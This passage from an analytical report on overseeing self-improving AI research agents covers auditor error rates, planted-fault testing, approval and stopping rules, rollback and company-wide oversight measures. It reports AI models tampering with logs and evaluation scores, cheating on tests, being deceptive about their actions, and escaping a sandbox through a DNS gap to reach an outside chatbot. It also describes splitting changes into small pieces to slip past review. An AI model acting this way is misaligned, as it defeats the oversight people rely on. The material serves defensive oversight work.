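ScientistOne is an automated research system that changes its workspace but not its own harness. In the hyperagents and Darwin Gödel Machine runs, which lasted 80 to 100 rounds, the final agents retained some findings from the first ten rounds.

These rates are alarming, but false alarms could produce much of them. A round counts as flagged if Luna objects to any edit in it. If Luna wrongly flags 6.3% of harmless edits, and a round contains ten independent harmless edits, the chance of at least one flag is

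1 − (1 − 0.063)^10 ≈ 48%.

The chance is 62% with 15 harmless edits and 73% with 20, close to the rates for the Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents. With three, it is 18%, about AFlow's rate. The main results don't include the number of edits per round, so a reader can't rule out that the differences between systems mostly reflect how much each one edits.

That is probably too pessimistic. The 6.3% comes from harmless edits that the researchers designed to resemble tampering, and ordinary edits may set off fewer alarms. At least one recorded case of tampering is also real, since the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the logging markers its developers relied on. But the 6.3% could be too low, because it leaves out any false alarms on the unlabelled original code around the planted edits.

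A manual check can settle whether Luna is as reliable on natural changes as on planted ones, so Wang, Zhang and Shao inspected a sample of its findings by hand. This gives the audit some evidence that doesn't come from the auditor. But they describe the check in supplementary material, and the rates in their main results are Luna's own counts, uncorrected. If people examined 50 findings and confirmed 30, for example, the confirmed share would be 60%, give or take 14 points, and the count for the Darwin Gödel Machine would fall from 166 findings to between 77 and 122. Checking flagged edits also can't reveal the ones Luna missed, so people need to read some unflagged edits too.

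The persistence result needs the same caution, because later versions inherit wrongly flagged edits just as they inherit bad ones. It still supports spending more review time on early changes, since a real fault in version 5 can reach every later version, while one in version 75 can reach only a few.

For the hyperagents, 59% of findings are labeled as concerning evaluation, which is puzzling because the system could not edit the official evaluator. These findings presumably concern scoring code that the agents wrote for themselves, such as their performance tracker. A fault in that code does not change the official score but can give later rounds wrong information about what worked.

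### When most edits are innocent

Suppose a system makes 1,000 edits and 2% of them, or 20, are tampered. With a recall of 74.9%, Luna catches about 15 and misses 5. With a false-positive rate of 6.3%, it also flags about 62 of the 980 good edits. Only 15 of the 77 flags are real. In general, the share of flags that are real is

πR / [πR + (1 − π)F],

where π is the share of edits that are tampered (the base rate), R is the recall and F is the false-positive rate. The table applies the same 2% to four of the auditors.

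| Auditor | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17 | 3 | 91 | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15 | 5 | 62 | 20% |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 | 8 | 31 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5 | 15 | 2 | 72% |

An auditor with four false alarms for every real find is still very useful if people read what it flags. At ten minutes each, reading all 1,000 edits takes about 167 hours, while reading the 77 that Luna flagged takes about 13. About one in five flagged edits is bad, compared with about one in 185 unflagged edits. Luna would be a poor choice for rejecting edits automatically, because it would reject 62 good edits to stop 15 bad ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash might suit that job better, even though it did worst at finding tampering. A team could let Gemini block edits automatically and have a person review the edits that Sol or Luna flags.

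The base rate of tampering matters as much as the choice of auditor, and it varies a great deal between models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports tests by Gray Swan, an AI security startup, in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and several other companies' models in 10% or more. These rates are per run on Gray Swan's scenarios, so they are only a rough guide to tampering per edit. If they did carry over, about 9% of Luna's flags would be real for GPT-6.2 Astra and about 34% for Claude Fable 5.2.

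A team can try to work backwards from the share of edits flagged, q, to the share that are tampered:

π = (q − F)/(R − F).

With 7.7% of edits flagged, the formula gives a tampering rate of 2%. But if the false-positive rate on the team's own code is 7.7% instead of 6.3%, all the flags could be false positives. The team has to measure that rate on its own code before it reports a tampering rate.

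### Ordinary bugs

Auditors can also look for plain mistakes. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. The company tested the reviewer retrospectively and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service.

All of those bugs had reached users, so the third that the automated reviewer would have caught were ones that the checks at the time had missed. Anthropic doesn't give the number of false alarms, so we can't tell how much extra reading people would have had to do to catch those bugs. It also describes the bugs as mistakes by its human engineers, but Claude now writes most of the company's code, and a Claude reviewer may be worse at spotting the kinds of mistake that Claude makes.

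An auditor does better if it can run the code. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a project in which 936 AI agents each led a research study over 12 weeks. Judging the agents' work from the manuscript alone let through overstated results and errors in the experimental code. One group of agents set up its own journal, where running the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when reading only the text. The auditors in the harness-tampering study read the code but did not run it. An auditor that could run the versions from before and after a change might well find more, and its findings would be easier for a person to confirm.

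### Whether the work was worth doing

Overseers of AI research also have to decide whether a proposed project makes sense, usually without a test they can run. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

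The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of pairs. The estimated rate for people is 77%, based on comparing each preference with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the discussion behind it. On the 50 pairs where one such researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

With 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten points either way. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had been guessing, the luckiest would have scored around 60% on average. There is some evidence that Fable 5 wasn't just guessing. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved with effort in both set-ups. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the best recall in finding planted tampering but scored near chance here, so skill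 at spotting bad code doesn't guarantee good judgement of research plans.

Baig and colleagues traced some of the failures to biases that would matter in any audit. Swapping the order of two proposals moved a model's stated probability by as much as 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs of proposals that answered the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. A team that uses a model to compare two changes can at least run each comparison in both orders and discard the verdict if it reverses.

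The human benchmark has its own weaknesses. Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. In the comments on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the people had been able to discuss their judgements and the models had not. One of the researchers accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another commenter worked out that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, so the study probably measures quick expert judgement. It still shows that a model's verdict on a safety plan is weak evidence, and that a single researcher's first impression isn't much better.

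Models may do better at choosing the next step in work already under way. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions, each just before a researcher took a wrong turn, and asked models for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. This comparison favored the models because Anthropic had picked moments where the researcher went wrong. To check the judge for bias, Anthropic also used 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

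Proposing projects from scratch, where feedback comes late if at all, remains harder for AI agents. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals written by AI agents with the work research communities later published. The agents often found the right general direction but did much worse at turning it into a concrete approach. Expert reviewers rated the proposals lowest, relative to human papers, on their chance of success. An overseer can reasonably let an AI auditor check whether an experiment ran as described and have people decide whether it was worth running.

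### Errors that auditor and audited share

A second AI auditor helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Luna misses 25.1% of planted faults and Sol misses 13.3%. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 3.3% of faults, or less than one of the 20 tampered edits in the example. If Luna catches nothing that Sol misses, both would miss 13.3%, or nearly three of the 20. The true figure is somewhere in between, and it may be closer to 13.3% because one company trained both models.

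The same problem can arise between an auditor and the system it audits. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues on activation oracles, which are models trained to read another model's internal states and describe them in words. The researchers built oracles from two versions of OLMo-2, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle under-detected the fixation it had inherited but caught the other one. The pattern held across 20 further models that each had a secret word. A company that builds its auditor from the same base model as the system under audit may face a similar risk, although the experiment used deliberately planted quirks and activation oracles don't read code changes.

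Planted tests can also share an auditor's blind spots. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the faults in the harness-tampering study and then had the highest recall on them. The matched pairs stop an auditor from exploiting Sol's style, but the tests still omit any kind of tampering that Sol would never think of.

An AI judge may also favour its own work. Inc. Russia reports a Carnegie Mellon study in which nine AI systems each attempted 15 open scientific problems, with GPT-6 Astra as the judge. It judged 21 of the 135 papers free of integrity violations, and 11 of those were its own. GPT-6 Astra may be the best system, but a biased judge would have produced the same result. Scientists agreed with its verdicts on research direction in every case and on scientific quality in about two-thirds of cases. A system can also learn what its judge rewards. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its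 Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. That is one commentator's impression, but selection by an AI judge would push any self-improving system in the same direction.

A team can reduce shared errors by using an auditor from a different developer and by giving its auditors different evidence. One might read the diff, another might read the external process log, and a third might rerun the tests. Ordinary programs can do some of the checks without a model. They can compare fingerprints to detect changes to protected files, count tasks to find missing ones, and compare reported accuracy figures with scores from a separate machine to detect false figures. Measurement validity is harder to automate because deciding whether a test supports a conclusion takes judgement. AI auditors and the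 people overseeing them can concentrate on questions like that.

### Keeping the auditor measured

An auditor's recall last spring is weak evidence of its recall today, because the provider may have updated the model, the code it reads has changed, and the system it audits has been through many rounds of selection. Reading a few unflagged edits is a slow way to notice a decline. In the example with 923 unflagged edits, five of them bad, someone who reads 100 at random has about a 44% chance of finding any of the bad ones.

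Planted faults are more efficient because the team knows how many there are. Each week, the team might copy ten real changes, add a tampered edit to some and a comparable harmless edit to others, and send the copies through the normal audit queue. The copies must never enter the archive, and the list of plants must be hidden from both the auditor and the system. If the auditor has caught 75 of 100 tampered edits after a few months, the team knows the auditor's recall to within about 8.5 percentage points. Even a handful of planted faults would have exposed the judge on Wang and Qi's platform that gave every training set the same score.

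Software testers have planted faults since the 1970s, and the same method can also estimate how much real tampering an AI auditor has missed. Suppose the auditor catches 30 of 40 planted faults, and people confirm that 12 of its other flags from the same period are real faults. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 12 × 40/30 = 16 real faults in total, and about four are still in the system.

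That assumption weakens as the run goes on. If a gate rejects whatever the auditor flags, only tampering the auditor can't detect survives, and later versions inherit it. Recall on a fixed set of plants could stay at 75% while recall on the system's actual tampering falls towards zero. The team should therefore keep adding plants modelled on real faults that the auditor missed but somebody found by other means. The plants should cover all five roles, since the systems in the study went wrong in different places.

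Tests with planted edits should include the person who reads the flags, because a busy reviewer may start to dismiss flags quickly when four in five are false. If the auditor flags 75% of tampered edits and the reviewer correctly confirms 80% of those, together they stop only 60%, or 12 of the 20 in the example. A team that measures only the auditor would think it was stopping 15.

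## Which changes need approval, when to pause and how to roll back

AI auditors and human reviewers can't check everything a fast system does, so a team has to choose what they review. It helps to write the rules for approval, pausing and rollback before the run starts, when nobody has a promising new version they might have to give up by following them.

### Sorting changes by what they touch

It is better to base approval rules on what a change can affect than on its size. A program can count the lines in a change, but the edit that overwrote an agent's accuracy with 1.0 was only two lines long. *HarnessX* divides a harness into nine parts, which the table lists. The approval rules are a suggestion and don't come from the paper.

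| Part of the harness | What an edit there can do | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and reward | Change how the system judges results | A person approves |
| Observability | Change what the logs contain | A person approves |
| Control and safety | Loosen limits on spending, looping or scope | A person approves |
| Execution environment | Change where tools act and what they can reach | A person approves |
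| Model selection | Replace the model that does the work or judges it | A person approves |
| Training bridge | Change which runs become training data, and so the weights | A person approves |
| Context assembly | Change what the model sees at each step | Gate, then sampling |
| Tools | Add or alter a tool | Gate, then sampling, unless the tool needs a new permission |
| Memory | Change what carries over between tasks | Gate, then sampling |

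The rule for choosing parents usually belongs to the program that runs the search, and changes to that rule should also need human approval. Even with approval required for six of the nine parts, most changes would still go through without delay, because HarnessX edited context assembly and tools most often. HarnessX can require human approval for edits above a risk threshold, but its developers didn't use this feature in their experiments, so nobody knows how much approval would have reduced progress.

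Labels alone are a poor way to sort changes. In HarnessX, added code attaches to fixed points in the agent's working cycle, and each point allows particular modifications. Code that runs just before a tool call can change the call's input and its approval flag, and code that runs just after can change the result the model receives. An edit labelled "tools" at one of these points could therefore switch off a safety check or hide a failure. The program that sorts changes should classify them by files, attachment points and requested permissions, and ignore the system's own description. It has to run outside the system, and anything it can't classify should go to a person.

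Some changes need approval because nobody could reverse their effects. A person should approve any edit that lets a version send email, spend money, publish code or supply training data to another model, whichever part of the harness the edit touches. A person should also approve moving a version to a less protected setting. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages for the company's models (sandboxed research, use by its own staff, and public release), with a safety review required before a model advances. Harness versions could follow a similar path.

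### Large changes that arrive in pieces

A system can get a large change past these rules by making it in small steps. Suppose version 61 saves the results of commands so that repeated commands run faster, version 64 names each saved file after the task it came from, and version 66 has the agent look through the saved files before it starts work. Each edit looks sensible and passes the gate, but together they let the agent find its earlier solution whenever a test task repeats. If reviewers read a random 20% of changes, they have a 49% chance of seeing at least one of the three and a 0.8% chance of seeing them all.

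If a gate rejects any edit over 50 lines, a 400-line change can pass only as eight or more smaller edits. Selection will favour whatever passes, so changes can end up split this way without anyone planning it.

The answer is to review accumulated differences by comparing the current version with the last one a person approved and treating everything in between as a single change. Git can produce this comparison with one command. In the example, the three edits would appear side by side. The comparison is often shorter than the separate diffs together, because later edits overwrite earlier ones. Size limits should apply to it as well, because a limit of 50 lines per change restricts very little when changes can accumulate.

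Reviewers need to read the accumulated difference only for the lineage of the version the team plans to use, since reading it for every branch would take as long as reading every change. If 20 of 80 changes are in that lineage and each is 100 lines long, they have at most 2,000 lines to read, or ten hours at a careful pace. They might do this after every four changes, which keeps each review within the 400 lines that AgileConnection recommends. They should also do it whenever the system requests a protected change, because someone deciding on a new network permission, for example, needs to know which tools the system has already built that could use it.

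A text comparison shows only changes to files, so the reviewer also needs a list of the permissions the system has gained since the last approval and the notes or database entries that later versions can read.

### How many changes to sample

Suppose a share p of changes is bad, and a reviewer who reads a bad change notices the problem with probability r. A randomly chosen change is then both bad and noticed with probability pr, and n reviews all find nothing with probability (1 − pr)ⁿ. To have a chance c of finding at least one bad change, the team needs

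n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − pr)

reviews, rounded up. The table gives the numbers for a 95% chance.

| Share of changes that are bad | Reviewer notices every bad change | Reviewer notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Carefully reading 59 changes of 100 lines each takes about 30 hours. If a good reviewer finds no bad changes among them, probably fewer than 5% of changes are bad, but that could still mean dozens of bad changes in 1,000.

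The formula assumes a large supply of changes, but a run like the Darwin Gödel Machine's has only 80. If four of them are bad, reviewing 42 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only one is bad, the team has to review 76 for the same chance. Sampling can't reliably find a single bad change unless the team reads almost all of them, which is the main reason to have a person read every protected change.

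A team with few hours could instead review every change quickly. Suppose careful reviewers can read n changes in the time available and notice a share r₁ of the bad ones among them, while quick reviewers can read m changes and notice a share r₂. Careful sampling then catches more bad changes when r₁/r₂ is greater than m/n.

The inspection figures from the section on human reviewers allow a rough comparison of careful and quick reading. In twenty hours, reviewers can read 40 changes at 200 lines an hour and find 68% of faults, or 140 changes at 700 lines an hour and find 14%. If 5% of changes are bad, careful reading catches 1.4 of them on average, with a 75% chance of catching at least one. Quick reading catches 1.0 on average, with a 63% chance of catching at least one. In the 1991 inspections, readers found roughly six errors an hour at every speed, which would make the two methods about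 equal.

So sampling catches only slightly more bad changes, if it catches more at all. Its other benefits seem more important. The team can estimate how many bad changes got through, and the record contains no approvals for changes that nobody really read. Reviewers who approve changes all day may also become less careful. Quick approval is better when most bad changes are obvious at a glance, because r₂ is then high.

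The team should draw the sample at random after the system has finished each change, on a machine the system can't read. The team also needs a rule for what to do when a reviewer finds a bad change. One reasonable rule is to read every change of the same type since the last clean review, because one bad change in a sample of 20 suggests there are others outside the sample.

### Running ahead of the reviewers, or keeping to their pace

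Suppose the reviewers can properly understand four changes a day. The table compares a system that makes 5.7 changes a day, the pace of the Darwin Gödel Machine, with one ten times as fast.

| After 14 days | 5.7 changes a day | 57 changes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Changes made | 80 | 798 |
| Changes reviewed | 56 | 56 |
| Backlog | 24 | 742 |
| Wait before anyone reads the newest change | 6 days | 186 days |
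| Time for the same changes if the system waits for reviewers | 20 days | 200 days |

If the slower system keeps changing itself while a bad change waits for a reviewer, it makes about 34 more versions, and the team may have to discard much of that work. A cap on accepted changes avoids this but adds six days. If the faster system keeps changing itself during review, the review becomes almost meaningless. A cap would cut that system's speed by more than nine-tenths.

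A cap can limit the number of accepted changes without limiting how many candidates the system tests. The faster system could then send reviewers the best four of its 57 daily candidates. This recovers some of the lost progress, though the team should retest the chosen candidates on fresh tasks. The team could also let the search run ahead inside a sandbox and put only reviewed versions into use. If the sandbox holds, this risks wasted computing but no harm to users.

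People in the industry make similar arguments about training new models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI development should move only as fast as confidence in safety allows (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*). He expects confidence in monitoring to limit the pace more and more, and favours combining further development with coordinated slowdowns. In August, Anthropic was less inclined to stop, saying that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were in place (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*).

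There is also a safety argument for speed. OpenAI says it is building an automated researcher partly because it might help solve alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and defend against dangerous agents. This is plausible, but it is a better argument for speeding up safety research than for accepting changes that nobody understands.

Slowing down also has direct costs. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the slowdown came while the company already had heavy costs. The AI companies have also signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging governments to help build tools that could slow automated AI development. A company that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors, which is probably one reason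 for the letter.

Limits on one system can also push work elsewhere. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra models to more secure research environments. Over the following week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the drop, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI reads this as researchers finding other uses for the computing power. Similarly, if a team caps one self-improving agent, its engineers may start a second one, so the cap should cover every system that relies on the same reviewers.

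### Writing the stopping rules in advance

Anyone deciding in the middle of a run whether to stop it must weigh a vague worry against an obvious loss of progress. It is easier to list the team's assumptions beforehand and stop when one turns out to be false. In the table, a freeze means the system accepts no new changes while the approved version stays in use. A full stop also shuts down the running agents. The numbers are illustrative.

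| What the team relies on | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The system can't alter its tests | Any attempt to write to the evaluator's files, even a blocked one | Full stop |
| The log is complete | A version starts without a gate decision, or the outside log goes silent for ten minutes | Full stop |
| The sandbox has no internet access | Any connection to an unapproved address | Full stop |
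| Safety isn't declining | A cumulative-sum chart signals on refusals, risky tool calls or leaks | Freeze |
| Reviewers are keeping up | More than 20 accepted changes in the current lineage since a person last approved a version | Freeze |
| The AI auditor works | It catches fewer than 24 of the latest 40 planted faults | Freeze |

The alarm limits have to suit the system's speed. A panel of five cumulative-sum charts with the settings used earlier gives a false alarm about every 190 versions, which is once a month at 5.7 versions a day but every three days at 57. A team that freezes changes every three days because of false alarms will be tempted to relax the rule, so a fast system needs a higher limit from the start. Changes to the rules should go through the same logged procedure as changes to the evaluator.

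OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how stopping rules can work and fail. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

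OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a stopping rule that the company has adopted. When its monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI also acted on preliminary evidence when it tightened security on 7 August. It had early signs that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, a set of thresholds it had written earlier. It confirmed the rating only on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Waiting for confirmation would have left Astra under weaker controls for 25 days.

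The stopping rule was tested in a real incident on 20 September, when a research model was doing a search task without internet access. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that when its searches did not help, the model tried to contact a public chatbot directly, and a proxy blocked it. The model then got through by another route, tested the chatbot with a question about France, and sent 18 more requests for help with its task. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) explains that the route was a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses.

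Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the stop came about two hours late.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any run of this kind continues. According to 卜's Chinese-language news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, one rule pauses training automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If acknowledgement alone is enough to satisfy the rule, it would not have stopped the September run, because somebody acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The August rule is safer because it makes stopping the default until someone shows that the alarm is false.

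The blocked request might also have been a reason to stop. US agencies published guidance in October that defines an incident as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies also define a "near-miss" as an event that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one. Stopping at every blocked connection would be impractical, because agents often try to download ordinary software. A blocked attempt to reach another AI system during an offline test is much rarer, and a team could reasonably stop for that.

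OpenAI's reason for the wider pause is a good model for other teams. The company said its safety case, the written argument that training could safely continue, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The escape disproved the assumption about internet access, so OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models.

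### Who may pause, and what permits a restart

An unnecessary pause usually wastes a few hours, while a late one can let a bad version produce many descendants. Anyone on duty should therefore be able to pause the system without asking permission, but restarting it should require more people and written evidence. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, as 卜 reports them, a colleague outside the training team looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

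The automatic stop also needs testing. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends checking and strengthening containment before agents resume. The agencies use "super intelligence" to mean highly capable AI systems. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists monitors, logs, network restrictions and the shutdown mechanism among the things to check. The agencies also recommend having a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or is tampered with. A team running self-improving agents could trigger the automatic stop every week with a harmless test signal and record how long the agents take to halt.

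OpenAI set two conditions for ending its September pause. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, in which people or AI agents attack a system to find its weaknesses. It then had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Its figure of 11 days counts from the escape, so the wider pause, which it decided on afterwards, was somewhat shorter.

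The attacks found real flaws, which is better evidence than a test that everything passed. But OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a more difficult route could remain. OpenAI also ran the tests itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a separate review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this when they published their findings on 22 October.

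Paused work can resume in stages. After the July incident, OpenAI examined each kind of work separately, gave priority to safety research, and let some work resume under new controls while the rest waited. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes an earlier, smaller case. The company had given some staff access to a model trained for long tasks, and paused that access when the model failed in ways its tests had missed. It turned those failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole sessions before it restored limited access.

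For a self-improving agent, the team could first run the latest approved version without accepting any changes and repeat the test that failed. A person could then approve each of the next ten changes before the team returns to reviewing only a sample. Someone who didn't build the failed control should judge whether the evidence is good enough.

### Rolling back, step by step

Suppose an archive contains versions 0 to 112 of a coding agent. Version 8 changed the agent's test-running tool to count timed-out tests as passed. The official score hardly moved because few benchmark tasks have slow tests. Version 112 is now in use, and customers report that its fixes sometimes make their programs hang.

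1. Freeze the system and preserve the evidence. The team stops accepting changes, takes version 112 out of service and copies its files, memory and logs. Nobody deletes anything.

2. Find the earliest bad ancestor. The team writes a test that reproduces the fault and confirms that version 0 passes it. That leaves 32 versions in the lineage of version 112 where the fault could have started. The team tests the one in the middle, looks earlier if it fails and later if it passes, and gets to version 8 in five tests. Each of these tests needs several attempts. If the fault appears in only 30% of runs, a bad version will pass ten runs by luck about 3% of the time, but it will pass 20 less than 0.1% of the time. Halving also assumes that the fault stayed once it appeared, so someone reads the diff for version 8 and checks that its parent, version 7, is sound.

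3. List everything that drew on the bad version. Parent links lead from version 8 to 77 descendants. The file-access log adds 12 versions on other branches whose editors had opened files from affected versions. With version 8 itself, that makes 90 of the archive's 113 versions. A version can only draw on earlier ones, so a script can find them all in one pass through the change records.

4. Recheck those 90 versions. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's average of $275 a round, a full evaluation of each would cost about $25,000, more than its whole run of 80 rounds. A scan for the faulty code is much cheaper. It finds the code in 71 versions, which the team bars from becoming parents. In another 11, a later edit had removed it, and eight had never copied it. These 19 still need a full retest, at about $5,200, because their editors may have relied on scores or notes from faulty versions. The team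 also runs the new test on the other 23 versions in case one of them made the same mistake independently.

5. Restore a sound version. The team loads the stored copy of version 7, compares its fingerprint with the record and runs it in a sandbox. It retests version 7 with the current evaluator and underlying model. It also removes notes that affected versions wrote to the agent's memory. If a sound version on another branch does better, the team may prefer to start from that.

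6. Replay the good changes. The lineage of version 112 has 28 changes after version 8. Eighteen apply cleanly to version 7, six need rewriting because they built on the faulty tool, and four go because they only worked around the hanging programs. The team applies the other 24 in their original order, testing as it goes, since a change that helped a faulty agent may not help a sound one. These tests use up part of the error budget.

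7. Review the result as a single change. A person reads the accumulated difference between version 7 and the new version before it goes into service. The gate gets the test for the fault, so that the system can't introduce it again unnoticed, and the log gets an entry for the rollback.

The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more versions the team has to check. If the team had caught this one at version 10, it would have had at most three to check. Sampling early changes more heavily than late ones is therefore a useful precaution that takes little effort, especially since some early tampering lasts until the end of a run.

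Replaying changes works only for the harness. A team can't remove one training update from a model's weights and keep the later ones, so it has to return to an earlier checkpoint and train again. After the September escape, OpenAI similarly decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run with further alignment improvements.

Around the same time, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a separate model, after comparing it with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the newer model was more deceptive about what it had done and more often went ahead without asking the user. OpenAI discarded the last stage of training and kept what came before, hoping to run new reinforcement learning on the same base model. It could do this easily because the public had never used the newer model.

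### What a rollback can't undo

Restoring version 7 does not undo what versions 8 to 112 did while in use. If they merged faulty fixes into customers' programs, those fixes are still there. The team can use the dates each version was in service to list the affected customers, and the outside log to find the particular fixes.

Finding out who was affected can take months. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, after reviewing its models' activity since the Hugging Face incident. In one case, according to TechSpot, an agent got around restrictions on an Australian government statistics site in June, and the authorities learned of it only in September.

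Leaked data also can't be taken back. TechSpot describes an internal OpenAI model that published a researcher's GitHub token, which works like a password, in a public repository while trying to cheat on a mathematical proof. A company can cancel and replace a token, but if medical records or a customer's private code leak, it can only tell the people affected and watch for misuse.

Models trained on a bad version's outputs keep what they learned from them. HarnessX, for example, has an optional mode that trains a small model on logs. If logs from the 71 versions with the faulty tool were used this way, the small model may have learned to treat unfinished tests as passed. The team then has to find every checkpoint trained on those logs, return to an earlier one and repeat the training without the logs. They can do this only if they recorded which version produced each training example. If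 the agent also published its code on the open internet, other companies' models may have trained on it, and the team's records won't show which ones.

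## Oversight across a whole AI company, by insiders, outsiders and the law

A team can roll back a self-improving agent because one archive records the parent of every version. A company whose models help build their successors has no such archive. About 30,000 agents were working at once in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Their code, experiments and suggestions feed into staff decisions, and the result is a new set of weights that nobody can trace back edit by edit. Managers see part of this work, outside evaluators see what the company shows them, and governments mostly see reports.

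### What a company can measure about itself

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and how this affects oversight. Some, such as benchmark scores and the share of spending that goes to computing, mainly track automation. The five in the table are more useful for judging the oversight gap.

| Measure | How a company would gather it | Main weakness | Who could see it |
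|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | A short survey at each sign-off, such as for a training run: did AI supply the options, the analysis or the recommendation, and who checked it? | Answers are subjective, and staff may play down AI's part | Governments, in confidence; it reveals strategy |
| Researchers' time | Software that sorts what is on each researcher's screen into activities, including review of AI output | Counts hours, not attention | Possibly the public, as company-wide medians |
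| Defects by level of review | Random samples of code changes, analyses and training logs, with the review each one had and any fault found later | Faults surface late, and companies define "defect" and "review" differently | Probably outside auditors |
| Subversion incidents | A log of attempts by AI systems to sabotage experiments, plant backdoors or manipulate results | Omits attempts that nobody detected | Governments, in confidence |
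| Permission lists | Each team lists what AI may do and what approval each action needs | Covers what AI may do, not what it does | Probably outside auditors |

Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting to governments for decisions and incidents. The other entries in the last column are judgements based on how much the data would reveal. Chan and colleagues think decision surveys, time tracking and permission lists are the easiest to start with, and defect tracking the hardest.

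Defect tracking is also the only one of the five that measures the oversight gap directly, but the numbers are easy to misread. Suppose a company reviews hard changes in detail and easy ones only briefly. If 8% of the hard changes and 2% of the easy ones later turn out to be faulty, detailed review appears to quadruple the fault rate, though the difference may come from how hard the changes were. To find out what detailed review achieves, the company would have to choose at random which of a set of similar changes get it.

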